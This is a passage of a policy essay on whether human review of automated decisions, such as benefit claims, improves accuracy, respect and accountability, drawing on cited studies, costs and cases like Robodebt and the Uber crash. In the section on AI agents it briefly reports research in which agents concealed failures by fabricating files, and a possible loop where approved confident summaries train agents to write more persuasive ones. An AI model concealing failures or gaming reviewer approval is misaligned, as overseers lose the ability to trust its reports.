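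The extra use of the algorithm couldn't improve accuracy in this experiment, because the alternative was an equally accurate person. In practice, people who refuse to use software may fall back on something worse. Suppose caseworkers get 20% of claims wrong on their own, the software gets 10% wrong, and software that caseworkers can adjust gets 10.5% wrong. If they use it for 66% of claims when they can't adjust it and 73% when they can, the office's overall error rates are:

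- Without adjustment: 0.66 × 10% + 0.34 × 20% = 13.4%
- With adjustment: 0.73 × 10.5% + 0.27 × 20% = about 13.1%

Letting caseworkers adjust the software's decisions makes those decisions less accurate, but it makes the office more accurate overall because caseworkers decide fewer claims without the software. This justifies letting them adjust decisions only if somebody is free to refuse the software. If the benefits office already sends every claim through it, use can't rise, and the adjustments only reduce accuracy. But if Parliament would ban the software unless a person reviewed its decisions, the alternative to human review would again be caseworkers deciding claims without the software.

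The participants were also adjusting their own predictions, so the experiment is better evidence about whether caseworkers will use a tool than about whether claimants will accept one that someone else oversees.

### Hours, queues and unequal treatment

A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Over 10,000 tasks, the first would need 960 more reviews. An office that compared the two systems only on accuracy would miss most of the difference in their running costs.

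Each extra hour of review also tends to bring less benefit than the one before. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, studied a rule with two thresholds. The software accepts cases that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. Widening the gap between the thresholds sends more cases to people, but their simulations show that beyond some point the extra review brings hardly any benefit. An office that reviews every case pays for that extra review too.

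If the office can't pay for enough review hours, claimants wait. Suppose each review takes six minutes and the office has 700 hours of caseworker time a month, enough for 7,000 of its 10,000 claims. If every claim needs approval before it takes effect, the backlog grows by 3,000 a month. After six months, 18,000 claims are waiting, more than two and a half months of work. Families without savings suffer most from the delay, including many whose claims the software had correctly approved on the first day.

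Human review can also make decisions less consistent. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers an employment service whose software recommends which job seekers should get training, while caseworkers in each region make the final decision. If the government chose the software to reduce unemployment among women, but caseworkers in one region care more about placing people quickly, their decisions may undo part of the policy. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that, even if caseworkers may change only a small share of recommendations, a government that ignores how they will behave can choose the wrong software for its aims.

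Caseworkers are there to make some of these changes, since one may know, for example, that the local factory has just closed. But two job seekers in the same position may get different help because they live in different towns. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, asks whether it makes sense for a decision to depend on "the lottery of which human reviewer one gets".

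### A price for the benefits office

The table compares three ways to provide human review at the benefits office, with staff time at £30 an hour. All the figures are illustrative, and a real office would have to measure its own.

| Who gets a review | Claims a month | Minutes each | Hours a month | Staff cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 6 | 1,000 | £30,000 |
| The 5% who ask | 500 | 30 | 250 | £7,500 |
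| Families whom a refusal would leave unable to pay for food or rent | 200 | 30 | 100 | £3,000 |

Reviewing everyone costs £3 a claim in staff time. Suppose it also adds 0.5 percentage points of error, which is the loss in the earlier break-even example for software with a 10% error rate. That means 50 more wrong decisions a month. If each does £2,000 of harm, the total is £100,000, or £10 a claim. For universal review to be worthwhile, a human look must therefore be worth more than this for its own sake:

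£3 of staff time + 0.005 × £2,000 of harm = £13 a claim

Most of the £13 comes from the mistakes, so the result depends much more on the estimates of error and harm than on caseworkers' pay. If each error did only £500 of harm, the threshold would be £5.50. If review reduced errors by 0.15 percentage points instead of adding any, it would prevent £30,000 of harm a month and offset the cost of the staff time. The office could then justify the review without giving a human decision any intrinsic value.

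The £13 is also an average over all claimants, including the 8,000 whose claims the software approves. Few of them are likely to care whether a person looked at the file. If human review matters only to the 2,000 whom the software refuses, it has to be worth more than £65 to each of them. If it matters only to the 200 families facing hardship, it has to be worth more than £650 to each family. The office could spend half an hour on each of those 200 families, five times as long as under universal review, for £15 of staff time per family.

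Review on request may even pay for itself. It costs £7,500 a month, so it needs to prevent only four more errors than it introduces. That seems achievable among 500 people who think their decisions are wrong and have half an hour to explain why. However, it doesn't help claimants who don't know they can ask or are too ill to ask.

### Whether dignity should have a price

Some readers will object that if a claimant has a right to a human decision, the office can't withhold it to save £13, just as a court can't skip a trial to save money when the defendant is probably guilty. Rights exist partly to stop institutions from making such trades. Pricing a human decision by asking people what they would pay could also be unfair, because a poor claimant can offer less than a rich one for the same respect.

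The reply is that every staffing decision already sets a price, even if nobody states it. A seventh minute on each claim would cost the benefits office £5,000 a month. By stopping at six, the office has decided that another minute of a caseworker's attention isn't worth 50p a claim. An office that hires too few caseworkers also limits access to human decisions, but it does so with a queue, which is harder for the public to see and challenge than a published figure.

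The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the UK's data protection regulator, puts the cost of reading the new guidance at £111 per organisation and cites savings of £4.7 million a year on legal advice. It also reports that 91% of adults are concerned about computers making important decisions without human input, but it gives no figure for what human involvement is worth to them or for the time staff will spend providing it. Adding up only the sums in pounds would therefore value human involvement at nothing. The assessment explains that evidence is limited and that many of the costs come from legislation rather than from the guidance.

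The reply has limits, because the price implied by a budget shows only what an office was willing to spend, and the office may have misjudged what dignity is worth. A society could also decide that everyone facing prison gets a human judge whatever the cost, and use prices only for choices beyond that minimum. But in the benefits example the objection is weaker than it looks, because £10 of the £13 is harm from wrong decisions. The office is mainly weighing one claimant's interest in a human decision against another family's interest in getting money it is owed, and that family also has rights and dignity.

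### The case for keeping people out

In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist more on a human in the loop when a decision matters more, even where automation does better. She thinks people should have a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans, and that institutions should have a duty to use it. In some circumstances she would prohibit human intervention.

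Lobel wants lawmakers to compare machines with the people they would replace instead of with perfection. The comparison should cover current performance, how many people each can serve, how well each can explain itself, how easily others can detect failures, the prospects for improvement, and liability. She blames the current preference for humans partly on a bias towards the familiar, and adds in a draft of the essay that laws requiring human deciders may reinforce irrational fears of AI.

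Lobel's best example is from aviation, where airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Here the danger of a mistake is a reason to take the controls away from a person, although the pilots stay in the cockpit. She also supports the California governor's veto of a 2023 bill that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks. The bill's supporters wanted to protect both road safety and the jobs of 60,000 truckers, which she thinks lawmakers should treat as separate questions.

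Human involvement can also keep people from getting what the law already grants them. Lobel cites Colleen Chien's argument about Americans who are entitled to clear their criminal records and regain the vote. The law makes them apply, which many find difficult, while an automated system could find and clear the eligible records. If an official had to approve each one, the people still in the queue would wait longer.

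Some of Lobel's other evidence is weaker. She cites an estimate that human error causes 94% of serious road crashes, but that doesn't show how many crashes automated vehicles would cause. She also says that algorithms in criminal justice reduce racial bias. However, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, reports that the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment tool, with 1,891 cases, found no effect, and that the impact of such tools seems very modest at most. Lobel could reply that judges still made the decisions, so the trial shows only that adding a tool to a human court changes little.

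Lobel also says that almost no laws require automation, though her autopilot rule is an exception. Crootof and colleagues note that the law regularly affects whether people stay in the loop.

A machine can outperform a person only at some goal, and people may disagree about the goal. This is the strongest answer to Lobel, and it also applies to Coglianese's right to a better decision. Pilots and passengers all want aircraft not to collide, but people disagree about whether a good prison sentence requires a human judgement. None of Lobel's six comparisons covers that question, so a lawmaker who relied on them would have rejected the arguments about dignity and answerability without discussing them. Clyde makes the related point that citizens, not technology companies or individual reviewers, must decide what counts as a right decision.

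Lobel could add a seventh comparison for the value of having a human decide, but the more accurate machine might then lose. She complains that lawmakers let privacy override every other goal, but a ban on human intervention would give performance the same priority.

Her proposed right to demand automation is easier to defend than her proposed duty to impose it. An essay in Noema proposes the opposite, a right to be free from automation, but accepts that automation can improve routine services such as renewing a driving licence. A benefits office could respect both rights by letting each claimant choose, if the public were willing to pay for the caseworkers. Letting people choose works less well for trucks, because other road users bear much of the risk.

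### Responsibility or explanation

Some offices add a person mainly so that somebody is responsible for each decision. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that this makes decisions harder to explain. They use the concept of an oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can pause and request an answer from an outside source. When that source is a person, designs differ in how often the computer requests an answer and whether the answers can change the result.

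| Design | At the benefits office | Explaining the decision | Finding who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | The caseworker can only let the software's decision through or stop it | Hard, because the software works alone | Easier, because she only let it through or stopped it |
| Endpoint action | The software prepares several possible decisions and she chooses one | Hard up to the final step | Easier, because she made one identifiable choice |
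| Involved interaction | She and the software exchange questions and answers throughout, and each answer can change the result | Easier, because each question reveals part of the process | Hard, because many steps contributed |

Suppose the software asks a caseworker 20 questions about a claim, such as whether a gap in the claimant's income was temporary. If the claim is refused, the claimant can learn much more about why from the questions and answers than from a single score. But if the refusal was wrong, it may be impossible to tell whether the error came from a particular answer or from how the software used the answers. If the caseworker had only signed the decision at the end, everyone would know what she did, but not how the software had reached its result.

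Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. Their mathematics defines the three designs but doesn't measure explanation or responsibility, so the claim rests on an argument about complexity rather than a proof. An office might reduce the problem by recording every answer and rerunning the claim with one answer changed, to see whether that turns a refusal into an approval. Chiodo and colleagues warn that the effect of each answer may remain unclear even with records. A rerun also can't show how the caseworker would have answered later questions if the conversation had gone differently.

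They still recommend more involved designs, because a person who sees only the final output may not be able to tell whether it is unfair. A caseworker who signs at the end is easy to identify, but that doesn't make it reasonable to hold her responsible for unfairness she had no way to judge.

An experiment found a similar conflict between responsibility and performance. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six actions, but for some people an AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. A safe action always remained in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

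People with only one available action decided faster and more accurately than the others, but felt less responsible for the crash. Those with two actions felt as responsible as those with six, but were not significantly more accurate. Performance improved only when people had no real choice. The participants were inexperienced and working in a simulation, and they may have felt more or less responsible than they actually were. Still, an office may not be able to get both a responsible caseworker and the software's full accuracy from the same design.

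### When the reviewer takes the blame

People may blame an overseer even if she had little control. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a morally bad outcome if she had worked with an AI rather than another human. Other studies differ on how much people blame the machine. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

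Elish, one of the two writers who described the "liability sponge", also calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, which protects the technology and the company behind it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. People blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake, and the chatbot stays in use.

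The best-known case is the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, in Arizona in 2018. Uber employed a driver to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it detected a woman crossing the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. It misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, partly because its programmers had not prepared it for jaywalkers. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

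The safety driver in the fatal Uber crash had been looking down for the six seconds before it, allegedly at her phone, though she denied using it. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that US safety investigators named her failure as the main cause. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to an Associated Press story carried by LAist. Chiodo and colleagues object that the law did not hold Uber accountable at all.

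The driver would have had more than 0.2 seconds to react if she had been watching the road. Her inattention was a reason to hold her partly responsible, but it did not excuse Uber for giving her a job that people do badly, which was to stay alert for long periods with nothing to do, or for building a system that warned her too late.

Courts could divide responsibility instead. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease, so the court made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. A court could similarly divide liability for a wrong refusal between the benefits office, the software company and the caseworker, although each one's share would be harder to measure.

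The risk of blame can also make reviewers less useful. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy and rate how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. The descriptions varied in whether an AI had recommended a standard or a nonstandard dose and whether the doctor had followed its advice.

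Among the Americans, a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose scored 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the AI had recommended the standard one. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 with the AI's agreement and 5.03 without it. The patient was harmed in every version, and agreeing with the AI gave the doctor some protection whichever dose she chose. The German results were less consistent. Agreement made a significant difference among physicians only when the dose was nonstandard, and among the public only when it was standard.

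Reviewers may be blamed more for disagreeing with software in one direction than in the other. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, participants judged radiologists more harshly for recommending less testing than an AI did, but not for recommending more. A caseworker might similarly expect more trouble for paying a claim that the software flagged as fraud than for refusing one that it approved. If she overrules the software only when that feels safe, she will correct fewer of its wrongful refusals. An office that employs her to find those refusals therefore has to support her when a reasonable decision to overrule the software turns out badly.

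## When a person is present but decides nothing

A caseworker has to consider each case, whether her office employs her to catch errors or values a human decision for its own sake. Suppose she approves 300 refusals an hour, one every twelve seconds, without opening a file. She corrects no errors, and she gives the claimants no respect because she hasn't considered their situations.

Sometimes the person present has no power to change the decision, whatever she is told. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells a story from the researcher Antonio Aloisi, who was put on a waiting list because an airline's algorithm had sold more tickets than the plane had seats. Two seats remained, and the staff gave them to the first two people on the list without considering anyone's circumstances. Aloisi concluded that the human in the loop was only a spokesperson for the algorithm.

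When the software is very good, token reviewers are hard to recognise by their results, because attentive caseworkers also change almost nothing. The two differ in what they would do if the software made a mistake. For example, if it refused a claim because it had read £400 of income as £4,000, an attentive caseworker would stop the refusal, whereas a token reviewer would sign it.

### What each purpose requires

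Susienka holds that respect requires someone to endorse a grave decision as right for the particular person it affects. A caseworker can't endorse a refusal she hasn't read, so she needs the file and enough time to read it. She also needs the power to say no, because if she must sign whatever appears on the screen, no one can tell from her signature what she thinks. She also has to tell the claimant that the decision is hers. She doesn't have to be more accurate than the software, and she could meet all these requirements for a year without overturning a decision.

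A reviewer can be accountable for a decision only if she has the authority to change it. If a claimant asks why she refused him, she should not be able to say truthfully that the system prevented her from changing the decision. She also needs enough information to use her authority, and the office needs a record of what she saw and why she agreed with the automated decision. If she can overturn a refusal only with her manager's permission, the manager should answer for the refusals he wouldn't let her overturn. Accountability is less demanding than respect in one way, since an office can hold a reviewer responsible for a decision she made coldly.

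Participation requires a hearing, in which the claimant knows that the office is about to refuse him and why, and can reply while somebody can still act on what he says. Older experiments on voice found that people may get some satisfaction from speaking even after the decision. But if an office invites comments it can no longer use, it should say so rather than pretend to listen.

If the purpose of review is accuracy, the reviewer has to correct more decisions than she spoils. This is easiest if she has information the software lacks or sees only the claims it is likely to get wrong. She doesn't have to meet the claimant or give her own name. If a second program caught more errors than she did, an office that cared only about accuracy should use the program instead.

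| Purpose | What the person needs | Which claims she should see |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | The file, time to read it, the power to refuse, and willingness to own the decision | Those with grave consequences |
| Accountability | Authority over the result, enough information to use it, and a record of her reasons | Those that call for judgement |
| Participation | A hearing with an informed claimant while the result can still change | Those where the claimant wants to be heard |
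| Accuracy | Information the software lacks, or skill at spotting its errors | Those the software is likely to get wrong |

One design often can't serve all four purposes. Suppose the benefits office sends its caseworkers the 2,000 claims about which the software is least certain. If the 200 refusals that would leave a family unable to pay for food or rent are no more doubtful than other claims, only about 40 of them will reach a caseworker. The other 160 or so families will get no human decision, although they have the strongest case for one.

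Checking a random sample creates a similar problem. It can show how accurate the software is for everybody, but it gives respect only to the people in the sample. The EDPS adds that these checks usually come after a decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample may suffer unnoticed errors.

The purposes also conflict over who should do the work. A checker who never learns a claimant's name can't be swayed by it, but a caseworker must know whom she is deciding about to treat that person with respect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends moving reviewers between tasks and sharing long jobs across shifts to keep them alert. That should help accuracy, but a claimant who explained her situation to one caseworker might then get her decision from another who has read only a note of the conversation.

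An office can avoid some of these conflicts by splitting review into two jobs. Anonymous checkers could spend six minutes on each of the 2,000 doubtful claims, which takes 200 hours a month. Named caseworkers could spend half an hour on each of the 200 hardship cases, which takes another 100 hours. At £30 an hour the total is £9,000, compared with £30,000 if every claim got six minutes.

### How review becomes token

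Pressure to get through the work can lead to token review even when an office gives its reviewers a clear purpose. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records and often issued a debt notice when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, they could in theory override the system and understood it well enough to do so, but many processed the notices without proper review. Internal targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

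In other places, reviewers have formal authority but cannot use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change it. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

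People who oversee a whole system can also be present without deciding anything. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Reviewers who fear blame have a reason to agree with the software, but they may also defer to it because they reasonably believe its predictions are better than their own. In Durham, England, police officers had the final say on whether a suspect went into custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed a tool that scored the risk of reoffending. If the tool predicted better than they did, following it may have improved their predictions, but it would have left them accountable for little beyond the decision to trust it.

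Time and authority may not be enough if the reviewer's aims are wrong. The EDPS describes a European study of 1,400 professionals that covered hiring and lending. Researchers tested one AI system designed to reduce bias and another that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A caseworker whose managers want to cut spending may likewise read each file carefully, but for reasons to refuse the application.

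Loss of skill is slower and harder to reverse. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Engineers automate a job because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check the machine. That person gets less and less practice at the job but has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". A caseworker who decided claims for ten years before the software arrived may still notice a strange payslip, but a replacement who has only ever approved the software's decisions may not know what a normal one looks like.

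Much of the recent evidence for this decline is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on reduced vigilance and critical thinking among people who use automation, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, though writing an essay is a different job from reviewing a benefit claim. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while newer systems require that person to authorise actions as they happen. This shows that the new job is harder, but people may still be able to learn it. A better reason to doubt that they will adapt is that people learn from feedback, and reviewers in a benefits office rarely find out whether they were right.

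These causes can reinforce each other. A caseworker with too many files reads them less carefully and agrees with the automated decisions more often. Her manager sees that she agrees with 99% of them and concludes that she could handle more files. After a few years, she no longer has the time or skill to disagree.

### Systems that act over many steps

Reviewers have a harder task when they oversee an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with little human direction. Suppose the benefits office replaces its software with an agent that requests bank records, writes to employers, decides which payments count as income, calculates the award and drafts the letter. It takes 40 actions on each claim and sends five of them to a caseworker for approval. With 10,000 claims a month, caseworkers have 50,000 approvals to consider. If the office keeps its 1,000 hours of staff time, each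 approval gets 72 seconds. If caseworkers checked all 40 actions, they would have nine seconds for each.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how people in this position develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Each request may look harmless by itself. If, for example, the agent mistook a loan from the claimant's sister for wages at step 12, the refusal letter at step 40 will follow correctly from the wrong income figure. To find the mistake, the caseworker has to remember or reconstruct what happened 28 steps earlier.

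The reviewer depends on the agent's account of its own work, which may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. They also report that experienced software developers take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents. Some treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passed its tests.

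Tired reviewers may make later systems harder to review. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. If a caseworker approves a confident summary without checking it, her approval may count as evidence that the summary was good. The next version of the agent may then write more confident summaries that are even easier to approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop and do not measure it. A developer could create it unintentionally by assuming that reviewers carefully checked whatever they approved.

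Their remedies include having the agent finish a meaningful stage of the work before it asks for review, so that a caseworker can judge related actions together. If the agent asked for one approval per claim, after settling the claimant's income, the caseworker would have six minutes to examine the figure that matters most. The office could also decide in advance which actions need a person, and let a program check anything that doesn't call for judgement. Another suggestion is that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. The heart-sound trial found no benefit from this, so an office should test it before relying on it.

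Some people expect that better-aligned AI, which reliably does what people intend, will make this kind of oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated this, and that systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. If agents do become reliable enough, offices won't need reviewers to catch errors, but a claimant who wants a person to consider her case will still need an attentive reviewer.

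### Trust that the reviewer has not earned

Having a human involved can reassure people without protecting them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, job seekers wanted a human almost as much when that human would never see the applicants the AI had rejected. In Sele and Chugunova's, participants who could adjust an algorithm became more confident but less accurate. Neither experiment directly tested trust in a token reviewer, but in both, people found a human role more attractive than its effect on errors could justify.

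People distinguish between kinds of human review when they are told how the reviewer works. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, adding a human who usually relied on the computer raised fairness ratings only a little over a third as much as adding one who always made their own assessment. Real claimants are seldom told this. If a letter says that "a member of our team has reviewed your claim", many readers will probably imagine a reviewer who made their own assessment.

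Wilson and colleagues call this use of language "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate the environmental benefits of their products. They blame the metaphor of the loop, which has two meanings. In engineering, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and sends instructions back, so a human in that loop can change what the machine does. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. Describing a caseworker as in the loop may therefore suggest that she has control when she only receives information.

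They recommend asking whether the human helps train the system or make decisions, what effect she is supposed to have, and whether any evidence supports it. If she has no evident effect on decisions, they regard the claim of human involvement as likely humanwashing. This test is useful when an office promises fewer errors. When an office promises respect, the test must also cover how the claimant was treated, since a caseworker may listen, explain and take responsibility without changing the result. A lack of evidence may also mean only that nobody has looked. Replacing the word "loop" wouldn't solve the problem, because an office could make the same empty promise about "oversight".

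In *Strange Loops* (2019), the American scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser separate two questions that the word "involved" combines: whether a person has authority over a decision, and whether she appears to. The table applies the four combinations of answers to the benefits office.

| | A person appears to decide | Software appears to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **A person really decides** | A caseworker hears the claimant and makes the decision | A website offers an "instant automated check", but staff behind it settle the claims |
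| **Software really decides** | A caseworker signs refusals that she hasn't read | The letter states truthfully that no person was involved |

They argue that a mismatch makes it harder for individuals to decide how to deal with a system, and for society to govern it. A claimant who thinks a caseworker has already weighed her circumstances may see no point in appealing. One who thinks she is dealing with software may not mention her illness, because she assumes no one will read about it. Voters who believe caseworkers check every refusal have less reason to demand better software.

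The appearance of a human decision may have some value because it comforts claimants, but the comfort lasts only while they don't know that the person decided nothing. An office also disrespects claimants when it has to mislead them to make them feel respected.

### What an auditor could measure

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The system must give the reviewer a way to intervene, and she must have the information she needs to evaluate its decisions. She must also have agency, meaning she is really free to overrule the system, and "fitting intentions", such as a commitment to fair decisions. Robodebt's staff met the first three conditions in theory, but their targets worked against the fourth. The Polish advisers lacked agency wherever a manager had banned changes.

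The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the same problem in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports the Committee's conclusion that a human's mere presence is "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention". The reviewer should know enough, and be independent enough, to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The Committee's recommendations don't bind the government, which had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

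An auditor can check some of these conditions by reading the office's rules and trying the override button, but he has to look at what a caseworker does to find out whether she uses her independence. The table lists four measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose, with a reason to be careful about each.

| Measure | Warning sign | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per file | Reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, or complex files take no longer than simple ones | Experience can make a reviewer faster, and an open file may be an unread one |
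| Disagreement with the system | She disagrees less often over time, or on more complex cases | Better software also reduces disagreement |
| Requests for information | She asks for nothing more when the stakes rise | The file may already be complete |
| Planted errors | She approves decisions that the office knows to be wrong | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

The rate at which reviewers agree with a system is easy to collect, but it can mislead because it doesn't measure how well they catch errors. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the benefits software gets 5% of 10,000 claims wrong, a perfect reviewer would change those 500 decisions and agree with the other 9,500. A reviewer who changed 500 decisions at random would also agree 95% of the time,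 but on average she would correct only 25 errors and overturn 475 correct decisions.

The office can distinguish these reviewers by planting errors. It could take 50 claims from families it knows to qualify, mark them as refused, and mix them in with the ordinary files. If a caseworker catches 20 of them, she catches about 40% of such errors, give or take 13 points. The office should also plant correct decisions to see how many she wrongly overturns, and it must make sure no family receives a false refusal. Airports already do something similar by sometimes adding images of fake threats to X-ray scans and immediately telling staff whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends the method because it keeps people alert, and it also gives them feedback they would otherwise lack.

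Planting errors is a useful test even in an office that employs reviewers to show claimants respect rather than to improve accuracy. A caseworker who approves an obviously mistaken refusal can't have considered that claimant's situation, so she has failed to show respect. Catching the mistake wouldn't prove that she respects claimants, because she might be good at spotting mistakes and still treat each family as a puzzle. An auditor could learn more by asking her to explain some recent decisions in her own words and comparing her reasons with the files.

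Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people have a reason to manipulate it. If the office required every caseworker to overturn 5% of decisions, they could reach the target by changing sound ones. If it set a minimum of four minutes per file, some would leave the file open without reading it. Using the results to change workloads and training would be safer than using them to rank employees.

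### The person the decision is about

All of these tests examine the reviewer. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on human control usually focuses on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks it matters more whether the decision subject can still understand, question and reshape the decision. Wilson and colleagues similarly observe that people rarely describe decision subjects as "in the loop".

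The criticism is fair, because a review could pass every test above and still fail the claimant. Suppose a caseworker reads the file for half an hour, checks the software's reasoning and rightly confirms the refusal. The claimant then receives a standard letter with no name, reasons or telephone number. The review protected accuracy, but the claimant had no hearing, can't hold anyone to account and doesn't know that anyone took her case seriously. Crick argues that notice, reasons, challenge and redress belong in the same system as monitoring and technical control. In UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee, states the basic requirement that people should know when AI is being used in decisions that affect them.

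An auditor could test this by contacting 100 randomly chosen people whose claims the office refused. The auditor would check whether they knew if a person had made the decision, what the reason was, and what they could do if they disagreed, and whether anyone had acted on the information they provided. Random selection matters because people who are ill, frightened or unaware of the software are less likely to complain. The EDPS recommends continuous feedback from affected people through surveys, appeals and anonymous reports, and wants organisations to tell them what changed as a result.

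Paying attention to the people a decision affects shouldn't mean making them do the reviewer's work. A right to question a decision helps little if each family has to find the software's mistake itself. But the people affected often know things that an audit of reviewers would miss. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated systems that deactivated drivers' accounts. Uber said it would appeal. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority found that human review had been inadequate, which an auditor might have learned from Uber's records of its reviewers. It also found that Uber had deactivated drivers without warning, which a log of how long reviewers spent on each file would not have shown.

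## Whether public preference should decide

If the benefits office's software makes no more mistakes without a caseworker than with one, accuracy gives the office no reason to keep her. It might keep her anyway, because the public wants it to. The argument for doing so has five steps:

1. For some decisions, the evidence doesn't require a human, because the system does as well without one.
2. Keeping a human in those decisions is therefore a choice about values.
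3. The choice affects everyone, since anyone may one day need a benefit and all taxpayers pay for the caseworkers.
4. A society should make such choices openly, and they should reflect what people want.
5. Most people want a human involved in important decisions, so the society has good reason to provide one unless people think the price is too high.

Critics reject different steps of this argument. Those who think software will always need supervision deny that any decision can be made without a human. They are right about claims that depend on facts missing from the file, but many claims don't. Lobel and Coglianese would deny that the office is free to choose once the machine is more accurate. If reviewing every claim adds 50 wrong decisions a month, as in the earlier example, some families suffer so that others can have the caseworker they prefer. This objection is much weaker where accuracy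 is equal, although review still takes time and costs money.

Susienka would also deny that the office is free to choose, but for the opposite reason. If a family facing hunger has a claim to a person who bears the weight of refusing them, voters can't decide to replace that person with software. Huq's arguments are less of a challenge to letting the public decide, because he argues against a general right to a human decision, and voters can pay for things that nobody has a right to.

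### Policies and rights

Suppose a town votes to keep a staffed desk at its library, although the self-service machines lend books just as reliably. The choice is justified if residents want the desk, know what it costs and wrong nobody by keeping it. They don't have to prove that service from a person has intrinsic value. Public preference can justify a caseworker in the same way. Some voters may want one because they distrust software, and others because they like talking to people. The policy could be reasonable even if the strong dignitary argument is false.

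A policy based on preference is easier to justify than a right, but it protects claimants less. If residents lose interest in the library desk, the town can close it. But if Susienka is correct about grave decisions, some families have a right to a human decision from the office even if 90% of voters would rather spend the money on roads. Wang and colleagues similarly say that job seekers' preferences don't settle whether any legal provision is adequate.

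A poll can help a society decide what human review to provide beyond any right to it, but people have to use moral and legal arguments to settle what that right covers.

### Preferences that rest on mistakes

One objection to following public preference is that people want a human because they wrongly believe that software makes more mistakes. This is true of some people. In Bambauer and Risch's survey, the majority preference for a human nearly disappeared once respondents learned that humans and software were equally accurate.

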